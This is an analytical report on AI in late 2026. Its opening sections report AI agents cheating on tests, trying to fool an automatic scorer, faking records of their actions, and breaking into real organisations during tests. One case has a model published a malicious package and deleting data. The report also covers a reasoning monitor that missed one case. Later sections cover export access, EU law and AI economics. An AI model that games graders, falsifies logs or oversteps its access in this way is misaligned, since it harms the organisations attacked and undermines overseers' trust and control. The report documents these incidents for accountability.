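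Many of these agents had an impossible task, because nobody could exploit the flaw in their exercise. Within four hours the group had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the *Brief independent investigation*. That would have been enough to pass, but the agents wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got their answers, so they tried to find out how it worked and how to fool it. This led them to Hugging Face on 11 July. About 700 agents joined the attack, mostly to learn about the scorer rather than to steal answers.

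The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and more than 7% of the records the investigators examined contained faked entries. All the fakes were small tests that a reader would easily notice. The investigators concluded that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and were usually trying to deceive the scorer.

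For the investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from the report. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It says it disclosed in the report anything important that OpenAI removed. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or a break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

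California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports. OpenAI had published its own report on the same day as METR's and promised tighter safeguards for its research model, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An unreleased internal model did most of the damage, while the released GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

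On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It later found the January case. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, the model's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the model connected.

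| Model | What it did | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | It disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but didn't check whether it had permission |
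| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | It stopped when it concluded that they were real, but in most reruns it carried on |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign that they had coordinated with one another or hidden what they did,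 which makes these cases different from the one at OpenAI.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30% of the time. A model that writes that it is in a simulation is correct here, so these rates may not predict how it would behave on the real internet. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to staff and confidential information. As written, the agreement gives METR broader access than it had at OpenAI.

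Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so better isolation alone would not be enough to prevent such incidents.

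The institute's spring tests used simulated networks without defenders, but by September models had broken into several real organisations without a person directing each step. These incidents are stronger evidence of what AI can do in a real attack than anything made public about criminals in the same months. They don't show that models could break into any given company, because the models chose whatever targets would help with their task.

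The models in the Anthropic cases ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. But one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Security professionals often need models with fewer safeguards, so programmes that help them may also expose their companies to this risk.

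### What defenders got

On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two new access levels for vetted defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and is meant for most security teams. Daybreak Red gives people who write exploits and carry out authorised break-ins access to specialised models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

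The two levels differ greatly in which requests the models complete. OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its usual filters and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps said the new model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve in weeks. OpenAI chose to publish his remark, which describes only one customer's experience.

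A model that refuses so few requests would also be valuable to a thief. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys, so that a stolen password alone will not open an account. A month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI advised customers to isolate the models from the open internet and regularly test whether they can escape that isolation.

OpenAI itself used GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for flaws. It found two in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which together let an attacker escape one of the browser's inner barriers. It also found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and more than 400 in the kernel of a popular operating system. Google fixed the V8 vulnerability. OpenAI says it is working with partners to report and repair the flaws in the other products,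 but does not say how many have been fixed.

Finding more flaws is of limited use if maintainers can't keep up, and GPT-5.6-Cyber may not be the best model for helping them do so. It scored lower than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of finding flaws and reporting them well. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports are sometimes shorter and less detailed. A clear report may be more useful to a volunteer maintainer than a clever exploit, because the volunteer has to decide whether the flaw is real and how to fix it.

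On 6 October, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels that security teams can apply for, and moved Glasswing's existing members into one of them. The system is much like OpenAI's and should make it easier for smaller security teams to join.

The number of patches has grown slowly. If the Cloud Security Alliance's count of 97 in May and VulnCheck's count of 202 in early September are comparable, open-source maintainers added about 30 a month. At that rate, fixing the nearly 26,000 remaining findings would take about 70 years. The real backlog is smaller, since some findings are false alarms and some fixes go unannounced, but patching was still the bottleneck in the autumn.

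### DeSantis's two claims

DeSantis was right to worry about the short term, although the best-documented attacks were not the ones he and Nolan had discussed. Within weeks, AI companies' own agents attacked real companies. Binance had an AI tool that its attackers could turn against it, which fits DeSantis's point that security teams were still updating their habits. There is little public evidence so far of what Nolan described as the main worry, that criminals or hostile states would use a model like Mythos to find and exploit large numbers of unknown flaws.

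It may be too early for mass attacks. The estimate IAPS cites and Jack Clark's forecast put the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview between about November 2026 and the autumn of 2027. On either timeline, defenders had most or all of the second half of 2026 before attackers could download an equally capable model. An absence of mass attacks is to be expected during that head start and is little evidence of what will happen afterwards.

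His long-term claim remains untested, because older software will stay in use for years. An early sign that it is right would be each new model finding fewer serious flaws in software that earlier models have already searched. The V8 findings are slight evidence against a quick victory. In August, OpenAI reported two previously unknown flaws in V8, one of the most closely examined parts of Chrome, even though Google has one of the world's best-funded security teams and had been a Glasswing partner since April.

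## European access to American AI, July to December 2026

Ordinary European customers soon regained access to the best American models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, and a week later the US government approved a general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. European governments and security teams that wanted Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, waited much longer. The US government continued to decide who could use new models and published no rules for those decisions.

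### The wait for Mythos 5

Europe did not regain access to Mythos 5 when the export controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic gave no date for restoring access to the foreign members of Project Glasswing, and because it has not named the European members, outsiders cannot tell how long they went without the model.

Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, and ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was confirmed about three months later, in September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the two sides spent months negotiating the terms, which allow ENISA to use the model only for defence. The export controls were in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between the offer and the confirmation. Washington's influence may have lasted longer, since Anthropic was still consulting it about foreign partners in July, but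 some of the delay was probably ordinary bargaining.

By the time ENISA started its tests, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not receive. ENISA says speed is essential because frontier AI keeps advancing.

### Britain loses its early access

Britain's AI Security Institute had been the best-connected foreign tester of American models. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 in early September, the first time it had been left out of testing an Anthropic model. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote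 that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The White House reversed its ban on 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

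Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1 it was at least 32 days, counting from Kelly's first article. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the White House "asked" the companies, while Butcher writes that it "ordered" them and that this was why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. A company can refuse a request or challenge an order in court, but after what happened to Anthropic in June, few companies would treat a White House request as optional.

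The institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it can no longer take early access for granted. They want it to do more work that depends less on that access, such as setting requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. That would give Britain more testers, but they would still need access to the models. The episode should also worry France and Germany, which have no testing institute that American developers rely on to the same extent.

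### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the US government's request, it instead gave a limited preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he also wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

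The delay lasted only 12 days and applied to Americans too. But in OpenAI's case the government made a request and the company agreed, with no letter from the Commerce Department, no licence requirement and no legal provision that a customer could look up.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to licensing. He concedes that no single step does. The June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, yet Anthropic had to withdraw two models ten days later, and OpenAI then waited for the government's approval before a wide release. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the order called for, but kept it secret. Conner also thinks the export controls on Anthropic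 implicitly threaten every other developer.

Conner's organisation opposes the administration on most things, and he cannot prove why OpenAI agreed. It might have cooperated anyway, to stay on good terms with a large customer. But most of the facts he relies on come from the order and OpenAI's announcement, and the White House's intervention in Britain's tests fits his account well. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to the lack of published rules, court review and control by Congress.

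An ordinary licensing system would be better for European customers because it would have published criteria, a procedure and usually a right of appeal. A bank in Frankfurt could then estimate the risk of losing a model before signing a contract. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that nobody outside knew which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

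Computing power is an attractive test for deciding which models the government reviews, because a developer knows how much it will use before training begins. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that developers can stay just under a threshold, or improve a model after training with techniques that need little computing power. It recommends using any threshold, public or classified, only to choose models for closer examination. The June order's classified test of hacking ability avoids some of these problems, but customers cannot predict the result.

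*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a wider shift from controlling technology to controlling who may use it and for what. AI companies then have to check their customers on the government's behalf. A European company could lose access to a model because of its owners, staff or line of work, even while another European company kept it.

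Congress could replace the secret framework with a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. None had passed by 4 December.

### What the EU can demand from American developers

The EU can't order an American company to sell it a model, but it can set conditions for models sold in Europe. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine a model directly, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect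 the models from theft.

The maximum fine for a breach depends on worldwide sales:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of annual turnover

A company with €10 billion in sales could therefore pay up to €300 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with sales below €500 million.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in the autumn. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers test models in environments the models can't escape. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients because their agents had hacked outside organisations during tests.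 Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. Information about the plan comes from anonymous sources. Officially, the Commission has only sent questions and is assessing the replies.

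Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents were taking part in tests. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released, so the exclusion seems to fit them well.

The Commission has at least three possible replies:

- Developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that come from a model's development as well as from its use. Bloomberg's sources make a similar argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.
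- The exclusion covers only the period before release. A small part of the activity at Hugging Face came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released.
- The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real organisations.

The third reply is weaker than it looks because the Act defines a real-world test as one that a developer runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on how a system performs. OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had set up closed environments, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition. The argument about risks from development is stronger because it relies on a duty written for this kind of model. But that duty may not cover a model that OpenAI never released, and the EU's courts have not yet ruled on the question.

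The Commission has also asked whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU. This could matter because the Act's duties concern systemic risks to the Union. If all the victims were elsewhere, the companies could argue that other authorities should investigate the incidents, although an agent that breaks into an American company could just as easily break into a French one.

These powers do little to secure access. The Commission's toughest measure, forcing a developer to withdraw a model, would leave European customers without it, just as the US order did. A large fine might persuade a developer to release its next model later in Europe than elsewhere. The power to examine models is more useful, since the Commission can demand access without waiting for the developer to offer it, but only to check compliance or investigate risks.

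The new powers may have helped ENISA, which got Mythos 5 about a month after they took effect. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before that date, and the Commission credited "constructive collaboration". Britain had no comparable powers and recovered its access through lobbying.

### Cloud, computing power and public procurement

The EU's other measures would reduce its need for American suppliers, but most were still plans in December.

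| Measure | What it involves | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Information requests, model evaluations, restrictions and fines | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Law in force |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Rules to expand European data centres and cloud services | Proposed on 3 June 2026 | Proposal |
| AI gigafactories | Up to five sites, each with the power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | Plan of April 2025 | Investment plan |
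| Structured access to advanced models | A blueprint and a secure testing platform | Platform due by the end of 2026 | In preparation |

The Cloud and AI Development Act could matter most, but it will not bind anyone until the European Parliament and the national governments agree on a text, which usually takes well over a year. In April 2025, the Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which would mean more than 37 gigawatts. Because grid connections take a long time in cities such as Frankfurt and Paris, much of the new capacity would have to be built elsewhere unless connections came faster.

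The testing platform is a smaller project with a nearer deadline. The Commission is developing it with ENISA and its own Joint Research Centre. It should give European officials a safe place to examine models like Mythos 5, if American developers supply the models.

EU law limits how far public buyers can favour European suppliers. The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires equal treatment for bidders from countries in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, including the United States, when the agreement covers the purchase. A city council normally couldn't reject an American cloud company because of its nationality, but it could do so if the company failed to meet a requirement such as protection from foreign orders. National security purchases can fall outside these rules, which gave France more freedom to choose a French supplier for its intelligence agency. President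 Macron's "European preference" would therefore need a change in the law to cover most public contracts.

Not everyone in Europe wants such a preference. At a debate in Germany, Sharinee Jagtiani argued for building digital resilience with foreign partners instead of excluding them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. Cooperation costs much less than rebuilding an industry. But Britain had cooperated with American developers for years and still lost access in September, without any say.

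### The promises made in Paris

France and Germany had set no deadline for their forum's catalogue of sovereign products or its assessment of digital dependencies, so buyers could not plan around either. Airbus's July contract with Scaleway was the clearest progress on the supplier changes that companies and governments discussed around VivaTech.

Mistral had more money to build with after its large funding round in September, but its target of 200 megawatts of computing power by 2027 would equal only 1.6% of the data-centre capacity the EU had in 2025. That could serve many companies that need a European supplier, but would not be enough for most of Europe to switch at once.

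The funding also doesn't measure how good the models are, and the American rivals that Mistral had trailed in the spring kept releasing new ones. A company that wanted a fallback closer to the frontier that no government could switch off had to consider Chinese models.

### Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

US restrictions make Chinese models more attractive abroad. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on American releases could slow US innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models to other countries. Reddie notes that US export restrictions have so far not covered open-weight models because nobody can contain them once they are public.

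IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. That gap matters little if a company uses a Chinese model as a fallback for only a few weeks. A company that relies on one all year also has to consider how often new versions appear.

A US rule that could slow Chinese AI developers took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had used foreign data centres to get around the ban on importing the best Nvidia chips. One of them, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip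 curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A simple calculation shows what that could mean for a customer. If a model is *L* months behind the frontier on the day it comes out, and the next one follows after *T* months, the customer's average lag is

*L* + *T*/2

This assumes that the frontier advances steadily. If *L* is seven months and a new release comes every six months, the average lag is 10 months and the worst is 13. If releases come once a year, the average rises to 13 months and the worst to 19. The lag would grow if developers with fewer chips also produced weaker models. A customer could shorten it by switching between several Chinese developers, whose releases fall at different times.

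The rule does not affect models that Europeans have already downloaded. It also does not seem to stop a European cloud company from running a Chinese model for European customers, because the computing power does not go to a Chinese company. A machine maker in Stuttgart that tested such a model as a fallback in June could still use it in December. But the model would be getting older, and replacing it with a newer one would depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best models, which they could stop doing at any time.

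## Returns on AI, July to December 2026

An AI company can lose money while its customers profit from what it sells them. Customers can also profit without any change in national statistics, for example if they are only taking business from competitors. Whether AI pays can therefore differ for developers, their customers and the whole economy, and the evidence from the second half of 2026 was different for each.

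### Anthropic's accounts

Yann LeCun said in June that all the AI companies were losing money. The best public evidence on this came on 2 November, when Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus for its stock market listing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

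| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Revenue per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Anthropic made an operating profit (revenue minus the cost of running the business) in the quarter when LeCun spoke, although nobody outside the company could have known that yet. Its operating loss in the first three months of the year was larger than that profit. The investor research site Sacra puts its operating loss for the nine months to September at $1.26 billion.

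Anthropic mainly blames its third-quarter loss on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than computing power under its multi-year deals. But it also recorded $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, for which it paid no cash in the quarter. Without those charges it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is weak evidence that Anthropic sells its models too cheaply.

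The net loss, which also includes financing, was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of this was an accounting adjustment, mostly for convertible notes. These are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As investors valued Anthropic's shares more highly, the notes became worth more, and accounting rules require the company to record that increase as a loss even though no money changed hands.

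The $895 billion in commitments is a better reason to worry. This is future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in further computing payments.

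Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover the first year. After that it will need much more revenue. The long contracts should lower the cost of each unit of computing power, but they commit Anthropic to paying for capacity it may not be able to fill.

Whether it can fill that capacity depends largely on what its bigger customers gain. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and together they supplied 74% of revenue. They spent about $2.2 million each on average, enough for a finance director to ask what the company is getting in return.

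Nvidia makes its money earlier, when customers buy its chips, whether or not they profit from them. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives Nvidia's quarterly net income as $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. That income was almost four times Anthropic's revenue. Nvidia's profits show how much companies are willing to invest in AI, but they give little indication of whether those investments will be profitable.

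### Prices, running costs and the size of the bill

LeCun predicted a crash unless the AI companies cut their costs or raised their prices. Prices for work of a given quality were under pressure to fall. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google's new model performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. Cost per task is a fairer comparison than price per token, because one model may need many more tokens than another for the same work.

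But Artificial Analysis measures what the customer pays, and LeCun was talking about what the developer spends. Google might be selling the model at a loss to win customers. The comparison is also between models sold at the same time, so it shows how much a customer could save by changing supplier, not how fast the cost of running a model has fallen.

Anthropic's accounts are more relevant to LeCun's question. The ratios in the table imply that its spending on computing and infrastructure rose 77%, from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose only 47%. However, Sacra points out that this spending covers more than answering customers' requests. If it includes training new models, the total could rise even as each answer became cheaper to produce. Costs were not falling fast enough for Anthropic as a whole in the third quarter, but the figures cannot show whether it loses money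 on a typical request.

Anthropic did not raise its prices to compensate, either. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may explain these reductions. Revenue would have been $17.6 billion without them, so customers saved only about 3% on average. Greater use added roughly $6 billion over the same period, ten times the amount lost to the reductions.

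A customer's bill can therefore grow while prices fall:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Suppose a hypothetical company gives a model 10,000 tasks a month. Each task uses 60,000 tokens at €10 per million, so the monthly bill is €6,000. The token price then halves. The company switches to an agent that works longer on each task, using 200,000 tokens, and increases its workload to 20,000 tasks a month. Its monthly bill rises to €20,000, more than three times the old one, and the cost per task rises from €0.60 to €1.

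The company still made a good decision if each task saves it more than €1. But companies have reason to automate their most valuable tasks first, so the tasks they add later may save less. The return on each euro can then fall while the total gain keeps growing.

### What European workers and companies gained

European workers reported more benefit from AI in the summer of 2026 than executives had the previous winter. The main source is a European Central Bank survey of about 20,000 people in 11 countries, which *AI adoption and the productivity promise* (Sondermann, 2026) discussed on the bank's blog in August. The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026) reports that the share of workers using AI doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. The median user saved three hours a week, nearly 8% of their working time. People saved the most time on programming, data analysis and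 repetitive tasks, and less on more common uses, such as looking up information and drafting text.

EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) reports that about 56% of workplace users in the ECB's June survey said they completed more work, and 47% said AI improved its quality. Those whose output did not rise most often cited the extra time they spent on review. Checking time also made the largest difference to the payback period in the invoice example.

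Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity. They and the workers who reported saving time may both be right, since saved time does not always raise a company's sales. Workers also have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and neither survey checked the answers by timing the work.

Even so, small gains are enough to cover the cost of ordinary office tools. If an hour of work costs €40, saving three hours a week is worth about €520 a month. A chatbot subscription at an assumed €25 a month would pay for itself if the employer put 5% of that time to good use.

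*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper from Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, finds that the spread of AI across European countries from 2021 to 2025 was positively related to labour productivity. The link was strongest for image recognition and the automation of business processes. Small and medium-sized companies used AI less than large ones in every country in the study.

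Colajanni uses a fixed-effects regression, which removes differences that stay the same over time, such as one country already being richer than another. This deals with part of the selection problem in simpler comparisons, but not with changes that coincide with AI adoption. If good export orders gave companies the money to buy AI and also raised their output per worker, the regression could still show the increase as an effect of AI. The data also end in 2025, before many companies used the agents they were asking about at VivaTech.

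### Why scientists save time but have more untested ideas

Scientists report larger time savings than the ECB's workers. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey with 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models and a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. The survey's 637 scientists from the United States and Britain said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

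But nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble (2026) notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with one of the study's leaders. Codreanu and colleagues explain that AI speeds up some stages of research, such as computation, which shifts the bottleneck to physical experiments and checking. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise reports that AI has helped less in the laboratory.

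Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month and its scientists used to produce 10. AI saves them enough time to produce 14, but the laboratory can still test only 10, so the backlog grows by four every month. The laboratory may gain something, because its scientists can now choose the 10 most promising hypotheses, but it would gain much more from a second set of equipment.

The scientists also said they spent substantial time checking AI's output, and reported a shift towards safer research questions. As a result, a laboratory could publish more papers but make fewer important discoveries. Many of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI to scientists, but this gives them no obvious reason to emphasize the backlog.

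OpenAI's study of its own users offers less evidence about returns. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The average scientist used over half of their messages for reading and writing, and followed up on about a third of the model's answers. In a survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this was a forecast by people who had already chosen to use ChatGPT.

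### Output per hour in the United States and Europe

If AI saves this much time, output per hour should eventually rise. At US nonfarm businesses, it was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) release *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first estimate, in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower.

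The nearest European figure is growth of about 0.8% in output per hour. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026) reports that euro area output grew by 1.3% over the same year and hours worked by 0.5%, and output per hour grew by roughly the difference. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the European one covers the whole economy, including schools and government offices.

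America's productivity growth of 2.4% is close to normal for the country, so it does not by itself show that America is getting a return on AI and Europe is not. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since 1947 and 2.3% since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT. It was slower between 2007 and 2019, at 1.5% a year, but AI cannot have caused the part of the improvement that came before companies used it. In American manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the latest year.

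AI's likely effect is also small compared with the ordinary noise in these statistics. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to add a little under 0.5% a year to productivity. Between its first and second releases, the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its estimate of annual growth by 0.3 percentage points and raised its estimate for the latest quarter from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%.

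European figures are also distorted. Ireland's GDP fell by 7.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and rose by 10.7% in the second, swings far too large to reflect changes in how hard or how well people there worked. Output per employed person rose by about 1.6% over the year in Germany and fell slightly in France. Companies in both countries can buy the same AI models, so most of that difference must have other causes, such as weak demand or layoffs in less productive industries.

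To measure the returns on AI, economists would need to know what output would have been without it, which no statistical office can observe. Data centre construction makes this harder, because it counts as output whether or not anyone later benefits from using the data centres.

The ECB's economists think some of the time workers save with AI may already be visible in the euro area's improving productivity, but a rough calculation suggests that not all of it can be. If the share of workers who use AI rose by 26 percentage points in two years, and each new user saved 8% of their time, the total saving would be about 2% of all working hours, or 1% a year. That is more than the 0.8% by which output per hour grew. Either productivity would have fallen without AI, or much of the saved time did not become extra output. The second explanation seems more likely, because many users said they did not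 complete more work.

### Whether organisations or models set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than its capabilities do. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think researchers should ask how to make trials faster instead of treating the delay as permanent. Two of them made a similar case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

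The scientists' backlog fits this view well. So does the gap between the hours that workers save and the output that statisticians record.

The speed of adoption is evidence against the idea that organisations change slowly. The share of euro area workers who use AI doubled in two years, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in one. But using a tool is easier than reorganising work around it, and many workers still use AI mainly to look things up and draft text, which saves them less time than other uses.

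A stronger objection is that the models cause some of the delays that look organisational. Workers spend time on review because AI makes mistakes, and a more reliable model would reduce that work even if the company changed nothing else. Better robots might similarly reduce the work of running laboratory experiments. Kapoor and colleagues themselves report that in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote, so the limit in those tests was the agents' ability rather than how universities are organised.

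Clinical trials are different, because even with a perfect model, researchers would have to wait to see how patients respond. A company where three managers must approve every change would also face delays that a better model couldn't remove. A study could distinguish the two kinds of delay by comparing companies that switch to a better model but keep their procedures with companies that switch and also reorganise. If output rises at the companies that keep their procedures, the old model was holding them back. If it rises only at those that reorganise, Kapoor and colleagues are right, and cheaper or better models will not be enough to give most customers a return.
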